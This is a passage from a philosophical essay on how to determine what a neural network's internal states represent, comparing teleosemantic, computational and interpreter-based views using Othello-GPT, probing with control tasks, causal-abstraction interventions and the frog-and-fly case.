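Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss an objection to the historical approach using Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that lightning assembles by accident in a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, and would acquire it only as Swampman learned from its successes and failures. By the same reasoning, a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match Othello-GPT's exactly would predict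 legal moves just as well but represent nothing. Anyone who thinks that a network's content depends only on how it works now will reject this.

Trained networks, however, have the required kind of history. In Rosa Cao's comparison with evolution, the objective function, which scores a network's outputs, corresponds to fitness, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to improve the score, corresponds to selection. Landau and Keren use the same idea to criticise claims that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The evidence for convergence is that the models' internal geometries are similar, but Landau and Keren doubt that anyone can coherently assess what those geometries represent without reference to a task.

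What training stabilises depends on the feedback. Williams argues that a language model trained only to predict the next token acquires the task of producing likely text, because training would not correct a likely but false continuation. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think that further training on human judgements can connect some models to the world.

### The frog's snap

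The standard test case for theories of this kind is a frog that catches flies. Light reflected from a passing fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, which excites a cell R. The cell makes the frog flick its tongue towards a particular place, and the frog swallows and digests the fly. The frog will also snap at a small dark pellet moving on the end of a wire. When R fires, several things are more likely to be present at once: a certain pattern of light on the retina, a small dark moving thing at that place, a fly there, and food there.

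Correlation alone can't choose among these, and looking for the strongest correlation makes matters worse. For any conditions C1 and C2,

P(C1 or C2 | R) ≥ P(C1 | R).

So R is at least as good a sign of "a fly or a pellet" as it is of "a fly". If R represented whatever it indicates most reliably, snapping at a pellet would not be a mistake, and any proposed content could be replaced by a vaguer one that R indicates at least as reliably.

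Shea asks instead why frogs with this reflex are around today. Earlier frogs snapped, caught flies and gained nutrients, which helped them to survive and reproduce. The flies' darkness played no part in nourishing the frogs, so Shea rules out "small dark thing". He also rules out the pattern on the retina, because it helps to explain a catch only through its connection with the fly, and rejects "something that promotes fitness" as restating the frog's success without explaining it. The frogs also needed prey that wasn't poisonous and normal gravity, but causal explanations don't usually list every absent obstacle, so these conditions aren't part of what the cell represents. On this view, the cell represents a fly, or food, at a particular place, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

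The phrase "a fly, or food" is deliberate, because the biological category "fly" and the ecological category "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success about equally well, and Shea does not choose between them. He thinks this is the right result for such a simple mechanism. The frog uses the state for a single purpose, and nothing in its processing could make the finer distinction matter. Systems with more interacting parts should have more definite contents, because the content assigned to each part has to explain how the other parts use it. The view does not always identify a single target, and its defenders regard some remaining indeterminacy as a fact about the system rather than a gap in the theory.

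### Candidates that always vary together

Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that a history of successes can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together. Suppose that, where the reflex evolved, all flies, and only flies, were small dark moving things. Every successful snap then fits both descriptions, and Fodor argued that natural selection gives no reason to prefer either. His objection applies just as well to machine learning, because if two properties agree in every training example, training never rewards the network for tracking one and not the other.

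Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and in a causal explanation we can't freely swap properties that merely apply to the same things. If the dark things had contained no nutrients, the frogs would have starved however many they caught. But if the flies had been pale and the frogs had caught them anyway, the frogs would have done just as well. Containing nutrients therefore has explanatory priority over being dark, even if the two properties always occurred together.

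In another of Shea's examples, the correlation is nearly perfect. A rainforest frog spawns in small pools of water, almost all of which are in pitcher plants, and it finds them by the look, smell and usual location of the plants. On some theories, the content is the property that best explains the pattern in the frog's sensory information, which here is the presence of a pitcher plant. But spawn in a pool outside a plant would do equally well, so on Shea's theory the frog represents water.

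The philosopher Frances Egan argues that this reasoning involves a hidden choice by the theorist. Many objective causal relations connect a state with its surroundings, and she thinks we prefer unmediated explanations because they suit our interests. Shea answers that his theory specifies in advance which causal relations count, and that whether a fly's darkness nourished the frog doesn't depend on anyone's interests. This seems right for the frog, where one candidate property caused the nourishment and the other was only present alongside it.

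The reply has less force when the candidates are not related in this way. In Othello, the position and the turn determine the legal moves, whereas darkness merely accompanies flies. Different legal moves on the same turn would require different discs, so one can't hold the discs fixed and see what the legal moves contribute on their own. Colour and ownership are even harder to separate, because no imaginable game separates them once the turn is given. For pairs like these, explanatory priority has to rest on something other than which candidate really caused the success.

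An older disagreement concerns how far from the system the content should lie. Karen Neander holds that a state represents what the organism is causally sensitive to and can discriminate. She argues that when a frog snaps at a pellet, its detection mechanism has not malfunctioned, so we shouldn't say it has made an error. On her view, the content is closer to "small dark moving thing".

Shea objects that a mechanism can fail at its task because the environment is unfavorable, even when its parts all work properly. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't flies, it will do badly, and the content Neander assigns doesn't explain why, since the toad would be representing its surroundings correctly. Her account also needs an extra principle to explain why the toad's state represents the object rather than the pattern on the retina. Peter Schulte, who is sympathetic to much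 of Neander's approach, has proposed perceptual constancy as that principle. A state that stays the same while the retinal image changes with distance and lighting tracks the object rather than any one image of it.

Othello-GPT complicates this dispute because its inputs and feedback both consist of tokens. The frog's inputs are patterns of light, but its success consists in getting food, and this difference lets Shea locate the content in the world. For Othello-GPT, an appeal to success doesn't automatically show that the content concerns the game rather than the move lists.

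### What success means for Othello-GPT

The training rule shows exactly what the network's success depended on. For a given list of moves, let L be the set of legal next moves and n their number, and let q(t) be the probability that the network gives to token t. When token t comes next, training penalises the network by −log q(t). In random games, each legal move comes next with probability 1/n, so the average penalty for that list is

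−(1/n) Σ log q(t), summed over the moves t in L.

The penalty is lowest when the network gives probability 1/n to each of the n legal moves. The position of the discs affects this best prediction only by determining which moves are legal. White has the same three legal replies to d3 and to c4, so the best prediction after either move gives each reply a probability of one third, with an average penalty of log 3, or about 1.10. A network that confused the two positions would therefore incur no extra penalty on this prediction.

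A network that treated the two openings alike might do worse at predicting the next move. If White replies with c3, Black's legal moves are b3, c4, e6 and f5 after the d3 opening, but c2, d3, e6 and f5 after the c4 opening. Training therefore rewards the network for eventually distinguishing the two openings. But the network has access to the whole list of moves at every step, so it could recover the difference from the tokens without having kept track of it earlier.

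If we judge by what the feedback directly rewards, the legal moves are the better candidate for what the network represents, at least in random games and for the states from which it reads off its prediction.

This does not exclude the board, because Shea's theory also assigns contents to the intermediate steps of a computation. In his example from vision, some states track the colour of surfaces, others track motion in small regions, and the brain combines them into a state that tracks a whole object's direction of motion. If an animal has learned to reach in that direction, only the object's direction explains why the reach earned a reward. Colour and local motion explain how the later state came to track that direction. Shea counts them as contents only if the external facts combine to make the object's direction likely, in a way that matches how the internal states combine to produce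 the later state.

The condition applies easily to Othello. After Black's d3, three facts together make c3 a legal move for White: c3 is empty, d4 holds an opposing disc, and e5 holds one of White's own. Suppose that the network has a state for each of these facts, and that the three states jointly raise the probability of c3. The steps of the computation then parallel the rule of the game. The earlier states would represent the board, and the later ones the legal moves. Each match would explain success at its own stage, and asking whether the network represents the board or the legal moves would wrongly assume that it represents only one of them.

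The interventions by Li and colleagues fit this account but do not establish it. Changing a disc in the network's activations should lead it to predict moves that are illegal in the real game. Its success should therefore fall as the match with the real board gets worse, but the match with the real legal moves gets worse at the same time. Williams suggests adjusting rival matches separately and comparing the effects on success. One could, for instance, edit the states so that they fit the position after c4 instead of the position after d3. White's legal replies are the same in both positions, so the edit would worsen only the match with the board, and the network's score on that move should not change. Yet this result would not show that the board is irrelevant, because the network might still be working out the legal moves from its record of the discs. Judging by scores on single predictions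 tends to favour the domain closest to the feedback.

The view does better with the rotated board. Under the half-turn mapping, the network's state after d3 stands for a disc on e6, which would make d6, f4 and f6 White's legal moves. But in training, that state led the network to predict c3, c5 and e3, which earned a low penalty. Only the unrotated mapping explains this success. The link between tokens and squares, which seemed an arbitrary addition to the structural view, has a clear role in this one because it is part of the history that shaped the network.

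In that history, a program generated the moves for the 20 million synthetic games, and no physical disc was turned over. If content depends on what caused the rewards, then here it depends on the program's own record of the position. A defender can reply that "the board" means the position in the abstract, which a wooden set, a program and a network can all record. This is reasonable, but it makes the board less like the frog's fly than the usual description of the experiment suggests.

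The larger difficulty is that the account by stages assumes the network computes legal moves from discs. A second network, trained on the same lists to the same score, could instead link patterns of earlier moves directly to legal moves through many separate shortcuts. The two networks would have the same task and history of rewards, but only the first would have an intermediate stage whose match with the discs helps explain its success. Researchers have to examine Othello-GPT's computation to find out which kind of network it is.

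## The view that the network's own computation picks out the target

Researchers have to examine what Othello-GPT's later layers do with its earlier states to learn whether it works out the legal moves from the discs or through separate shortcuts. Much interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, implicitly assumes that facts of this kind also determine what a state represents. On this view, a state represents whatever later processing reads from it.

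Computer memory shows the appeal of the idea. The pattern 01000001 stands for the number 65 if the next instruction adds it to another number, and for the letter A if the next instruction prints it as text. Since the pattern is the same, the difference must come from the program that reads it. On this view, how the program came about doesn't matter, so Othello-GPT and a network whose randomly generated weights happen to match it have the same contents, unlike on Shea's theory.

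### Harding's conditions

Since probes detect information rather than use, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out, Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines them with interventions. She divides a network at a chosen layer. The part before it turns an input s into activations h, and the part after it turns h into an output. A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z of the inputs if they meet three conditions:

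1. *Information*: the activations carry information about Z.
2. *Use*: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

Harding offers these as building blocks for different theories of representation and not as a complete theory.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe. The amount of information that the activations carry about Z is

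I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss on new inputs shows that little uncertainty remains.

Testing for use is harder, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode Z. Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for the ways in which they might do so. If g is a probe for Z and a is an edit to the activations, the edit must make every plausible probe less certain:

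H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

The edit must also leave what probes predict about other properties almost unchanged. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. An edit that hides whether the subject is singular or plural should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time, that change doesn't show that it was using the subject's grammatical number.

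To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with a case the model gets wrong. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

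Philosophers disagree about whether to include this last condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for deciding whether a model has beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. But the condition is useful for the question of targets, because rival targets imply different mistakes.

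The mistakes the test detects depend on the task, which Harding lets the researcher stipulate. She can therefore set aside the dispute about whether training connects a language model to the world. But the choice of task can change whether the test finds an error. In the earlier example, a state leaves d3 empty after Black opens there, which is wrong about the board but not about White's legal moves. If the task is to predict the next move, correcting the state should improve nothing, so the test finds no error. If the task is to report the position, the same correction should improve the output. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation should not make representation relative to a task in this way.

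Correlated properties are a further problem because a researcher may be unable to change one without changing the other. Harding suggests extending the gradient method, which Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, by penalizing edits that shift the output of a probe for another property. This works only if one property can change without the other. With White to move, for example, no edit can change d4 from black to white while leaving it "yours". Harding accepts that in some cases like this there may be no fact of the matter about which property the activations represent.

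### Relations that some operation computes

Harding's conditions concern single properties. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory applies a similar idea to relations. He argues that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it. Adding more dimensions along which vehicles can differ doesn't add content unless the network also has an operation that responds to those differences.

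His main example is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of network that Othello-GPT is) moves information between places in its input. For two places i and j, with activations h_i and h_j, an attention head computes the score

(h_i W_Q) · (h_j W_K) / √d,

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, the dot stands for the dot product, and d is the number of dimensions in which the head works. The scores determine how much information flows from each place to place i. They depend on how the two activation patterns relate to each other, so the relation itself affects later processing. Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, which compresses everything it has read into a single state and has no operation for comparing the vectors of separate items.

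Mallory's condition gives a definite way to test claims about structure. The rough grid that Beckmann and Queloz found among the directions for Othello squares would represent the layout of the board only if some operation took the closeness of those directions as an input. However, the condition selects among relations inside the network, not among the outside relations they might match. Finding an attention head that responds to the closeness of colour words therefore doesn't settle Williams's question of whether the model represents the colours or only the statistics of the words.

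### Why researchers prefer simple readouts

If later processing determines content, a probe should read activations roughly as the later layers do, which is one argument for a simple, usually linear, readout. Every attention head and every block of neurons in a standard transformer begins by rescaling the activations and multiplying them by a matrix, which amounts to taking weighted sums. A property is therefore available to the next operation if a weighted sum can recover it, but not if recovering it takes several non-linear steps, even when the activations contain all the necessary information.

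The more common argument is that a powerful probe may compute a property the network never computes, so researchers need to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

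| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but could memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's nearly identical accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining probes, did not reliably help. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

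That last explanation shows a weakness of the method. A layer that keeps the identity of each word makes the random task easier, so success on random tags depends partly on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe.

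Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other sources of false success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states recover an answer when patched into a model. Earlier states in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

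The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But random labels control only for memorisation. They don't rule out a rival property that also follows a real pattern. In Othello, probes for colour and for ownership could both be highly selective. The choice of readout can also favour one property over the other, since colour can be worked out from ownership and whose turn it is, but not with a weighted sum. This would explain why linear probes did well with "mine" and "yours" after doing poorly with black and white.

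### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the problem of powerful probes also arises for interventions, even though interventions test what the network does with its activations. The paper examines causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm.

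One of their tasks shows how such a test works. A small network receives four lists of numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has to compute

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm works out whether x₁ equals x₂, stores the result in a variable v, and then uses v to find the answer. To look for v in the network, the researcher uses an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as new coordinates and reserves some of them for v. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, producing activations h₁ and h₂, and then makes the swap

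h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁), with the coordinates for v taken from φ(h₂)).

The network then finishes its computation from h′. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap of v. Researchers train φ to maximize this accuracy. They usually restrict φ to linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

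Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit the test becomes trivial. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has room to lay out the steps of the algorithm in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
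5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that gives the correct outputs for the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map, however the algorithm computes those outputs. This holds as long as the interventions only swap in values that other inputs can produce.

Since every layer keeps all the information about the input, the proof can use a φ complicated enough to compute v and put it in a separate coordinate, while the spare coordinates hold whatever else is needed. A swap may create a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any activations that lead the network to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The intervention therefore succeeds whether or not the network computed v.

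The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs. The theorem doesn't show that training can find the required map, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments.

For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues used a three-layer network that was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, two algorithms based on equality matched the third layer much less well than the earlier layers, from which a researcher might conclude that the network handles equality mainly in those earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights. One algorithm that only copied x₁ stayed near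 50% with every type of map, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps.

The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation was "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly when the models had random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training.

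These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights doesn't identify who receives the mango, so the map must have supplied that computation. Powerful probes raise the same problem. If the map is allowed to be arbitrarily complex, a successful intervention shows what the network and the map can do together, not what the network computes by itself.

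### Many explanations for one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively and found many rival explanations without training any alignment map. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1.

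Several algorithms give this result. One is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". When A and B are both 1, both intermediate results are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second. An account of what the network's states convey would therefore depend on which algorithm the network implements.

Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies for finding out what a network computes. The first starts from an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that could carry each intermediate result. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The second strategy starts from a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates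 that fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

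When the researchers trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but they found no significant further drop beyond four gates. Perhaps a network that computes more gates has fewer unused parts that could support an alternative explanation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in language models.

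The totals overstate how much is uncertain about targets. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network. But such explanations can be the same in what they say the network represents and differ only in which part of the network represents it, and a network may well keep the same information in two places. It is more important that both candidate algorithms passed the test perfectly, because they assign different contents to the intermediate states.

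### Ways to narrow the field

A natural response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that a network encodes each property in directions or flat subspaces of its activations. A stricter rule would require each variable to have its own neurons, which assumes that single neurons are the natural units of representation. The evidence for linearity is mixed. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more successful as the model improved at the task, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may supply some of the computation. Other researchers have found recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form, which a linear map would miss.

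The restriction is also partly circular. Someone who searches only for linear encodings can't use the results to show that networks have no others. Harding's approach offers a better justification because it bases the restriction on what the later layers can plausibly decode. But those layers contain non-linear steps, and Harding regards the choice of plausible probes as an open problem.

Another response is to require a map to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on mango sentences with one set of names and tested it on mango sentences with another, the match became poor. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. The requirement assumes that the network encodes a variable in the same way for all inputs. A map might fail the test on a network that relied on many separate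 shortcuts, even though the network actually used each of them. Whether a map passes also depends on how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, since the non-linear maps did generalise to unseen inputs of the same kind.

At best, this test rules out maps that memorise. It cannot choose between two explanations that both generalise, such as the rival accounts of XOR, which already covered every combination of inputs. Méloux and colleagues consider preferring the explanation with the fewest parts, but doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an account. They think it is more promising to require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out.

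One could instead accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, they may not need it to be the only one. This reply assumes the least about how networks encode information, since it allows that the facts about encoding may not single out one algorithm. It also gives up the claim that the network's computation determines a single target. Someone who gives this reply can still assert whatever all the explanations have in common, but has to choose among them on practical grounds.

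### What interventions can tell apart

Interventions can separate two candidates when they predict different outputs. Suppose one algorithm stores the discs and works out the legal moves from them, while a rival stores a separate yes or no for each move. After Black's d3, changing the record of d4 to white in the first algorithm removes c3 and adds d2, d6 and f4. In the rival, one can remove c3 without changing any other move. A researcher could look for either pattern in the network.

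Such results still need careful interpretation. An edit may fail because a back-up mechanism restores the original information, as happened when Li and colleagues edited only one layer. An edit may also succeed only because it activates a normally dormant pathway. Harding's requirement that the output change in the expected way helps with both problems, but only if the researcher has worked out in advance how the output should change under each candidate.

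Some pairs of candidates never predict different outputs. Let an algorithm store a variable v and compute its output as f(v), and let g be any one-to-one recoding of the values of v. A second algorithm can store w = g(v) and compute f(g⁻¹(w)). Copying w from one run into another has exactly the same effect as copying v, because

f(g⁻¹(g(v))) = f(v).

No swap of this kind can favour either algorithm, however many a researcher tries.

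With White to move, colour and ownership are related in this way, since "black" means "yours" and "white" means "mine". But the recoding changes with the turn, so a swap between positions with different players to move can separate them. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the game d3, c3, in which White's move has turned d4 white and Black is to move, then copies the network's record of d4 into its state after d3 alone, when White is to move. If the record is about colour, it will mark d4 as white in the new state, and the predicted moves should become c5, d2, d6, e3 and f4. If it is about ownership, it marked d4 as "yours" in both games, and the predictions should remain c3, c5 and e3. Swaps between positions with the same player to move would not reveal this difference. The test also needs a restricted map, because an arbitrary one could be trained to produce either result.

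Unlike sameness of structure, the view can therefore distinguish between isomorphic descriptions. Descriptions of a position by colour and by ownership are isomorphic once each includes whose turn it is, but a network can store the pieces of those descriptions separately, and interventions can reveal which pieces it stores.

No comparable test can distinguish the board from the move lists if both descriptions pick out the same variable. "d4 is black" is true of a position exactly when the list of moves that led to it belongs to a certain large set. Whether a researcher says that the network's state represents the disc or membership of this set, the state has the same values in every run and every swap has the same predicted effect. The half-turn of the board creates a similar problem, since calling the record of d3 a record of e6 changes nothing in the computation. A researcher can choose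 between such descriptions only by appealing to something outside the network's processing, such as its training history or the interests of the people who study it.

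## The view that interpreters choose the target, or that there is no single one

Sometimes two descriptions of a state fit its structure, its history and the network's computation equally well. One view is that people then determine which target the state represents by choosing to treat it as standing for that target. Another is that nothing determines a single target, because the state's content is real but too coarse to distinguish between the two descriptions.

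These positions are easy to confuse because both deny that the facts about the network single out one target. But they disagree about what a researcher does by choosing a label. On the user-set view, treating a state as a record of the board can make the board its target. On the coarse-content view, the label draws a distinction that the state lacks, and choosing the label can't add that distinction to the state.

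### Maps, models and their users

The user-set view is most familiar from the philosophy of science. An inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city, so similarity can't be all that makes it about the city. Some philosophers conclude that users' intentions are enough to determine a model's target. A user might suppose that the model resembles the target, or might let parts of the model stand for parts of the target, as symbols on a map stand for metro stations. The model misrepresents its target if the user's inferences from it are false.

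Ruyant objects that this gives users too much freedom. Someone who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing an accurate map of Lisbon, not using an inaccurate map of Brussels. If use alone determined the target, misuse would be impossible. Ruyant therefore argues that the target depends on norms of appropriate use, which come from a model's makers, from institutions or from established practice. The Lotka–Volterra equations represent predators and prey because scientists accept that use of them. Similarity may explain why scientists adopted the norm, but it doesn't determine what the equations represent.

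Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, and suggests that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a model of Go games. By the same reasoning, Othello-GPT would be a model of Othello games. This reasoning does little to explain what its internal states represent, since nobody designed them for any use. But a researcher who trains a probe on those states becomes a user of them. The probe turns activations into something like a map, with the researcher's labels as its legend.

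### Mathematical content and its gloss

Frances Egan has developed a more detailed account for cognitive science. In *How to think about mental content* (2014), she explains that a device adds if someone can map its physical states to numbers so that, whenever it enters the state mapped to n and then the state mapped to m, this causes it to enter the state mapped to n + m. The numbers are the *mathematical content* of the states.

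Her main example is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. Its inputs represent light intensity at points in an image, and its outputs represent how quickly that intensity changes across the image. The same filter could be used for hearing in another part of the brain and would still compute the same function, so its mathematical content doesn't depend on its surroundings.

The filter helps an animal see because, in our environment, sharp changes in intensity often mark the boundaries of objects. Egan includes this fact in the theory proper, along with the function, the algorithm and the physical structures that carry out the algorithm. She thinks these are enough to explain the animal's success. She treats the further claim that the filter helps the animal represent edges as a *gloss*, which connects the computation to the ability the theorist wanted to explain. The linguist Noam Chomsky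 is more radical and holds that there is no meaningful question about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly.

Egan illustrates the role of the gloss with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows, which also helps animals see. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. This label would be as scientifically respectable as "edge" but less helpful to readers on Earth, so the choice of label depends partly on the audience.

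How a state is interpreted also depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, suggests that a theorist might interpret the frog's state as meaning "fly" to explain the frog's place in its ecosystem, "food" to explain how the state helps it survive, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

The best argument for this account is that it fits how researchers choose labels. Before training a probe, they have to decide which property to look for, and they choose one that bears on what they want to explain. Some Othello researchers probed for colour, for instance, and others for ownership. Landau and Keren observe that machine-learning researchers usually talk about representation without a full account of what determines its content. If Egan is right, they don't need one for this kind of work.

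### Can a chosen label be wrong?

On the simplest user-set view, researchers choose what a network's internal structure represents, so their claims about the target cannot be false. A researcher could decide that the network's record of d3 stands for the weather in Brussels. That choice could not be mistaken, even though forecasts based on it would be poor.

Egan's account is stricter, and Mace and Roskies object to it in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. They argue that neuroscientists can't identify vehicles without first assigning content. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with some variable, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat that variable as what the signals represent. They then revise both the content and their idea of the vehicle, perhaps moving from single cells to populations of cells. Mace and Roskies conclude that assigning content is too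 central to discovery to lie outside the theory.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the variable is not itself the content, and that the variable's relation to the vehicle is an objective fact that belongs to the theory proper. A provisional label can help researchers find the vehicle, and they can change the label once they understand the mechanism better. Applied to a probe, this means tests can show that the claim "this direction tracks whether d4 is black" is false. Researchers choose only among the descriptions that pass those tests.

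This answers the worry about falsehood, provided the theory proper doesn't depend on the same kind of choice. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, points out that if content about the world helps identify which computation a system performs, and that content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. *Troubles with mathematical contents* adds that mathematical contents themselves are not determinate. For example, two algorithms with different intermediate results perfectly fitted the small XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied. Egan could reply that both algorithms describe the same physical causes and effects, but the mathematical content of the network's neurons would then depend on which description a researcher preferred.

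Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content does more than Egan allows. His example is a study by Chang and Tsao of how macaques recognise faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that a cell's response depended on the dot product

f · a,

where f is the list of numbers for the face and a is a list that records which features affect the cell and how strongly. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Since both kinds compute a dot product, Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao distinguished them by content and not by mathematical function.

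Egan has a good reply. The two kinds of cell have different values of a, which correlate with features of faces, and she already includes correlations of this sort in the theory proper. The study shows that the explanation needs facts about the outside world, but not that only one description of those facts is right.

Heemskerk's proposed limit on content is more useful here. Researchers can often extract more information from a brain area than the rest of the brain can, so he restricts the area's content to what other areas can decode. A label beyond this limit would be wrong whatever the researcher wanted to explain. However, like the interventions on networks, the limit can't be used to decide between two properties that always occur together.

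Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, questions the inference that if several labels are acceptable, we must choose among them according to our interests. Even if nobody can state exactly what a toad's neurons represent, the mechanism, the system it belongs to and the environment still rule out most candidates. It doesn't follow that the neurons represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on what we want to explain. Someone who accepts this can hold that the neurons have real content that is less precise than our words.

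### Content that is real but coarse

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends this position for theories that base content on evolutionary purpose. The usual candidates for what the frog's state represents form a series. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Earlier candidates are more likely to be true when the state occurs, because a pellet is a small dark moving thing but isn't food, while later ones explain more of the benefit when they are true. The history of the frog's success involves all of them, and Bergman sees no reason in that history to prefer one.

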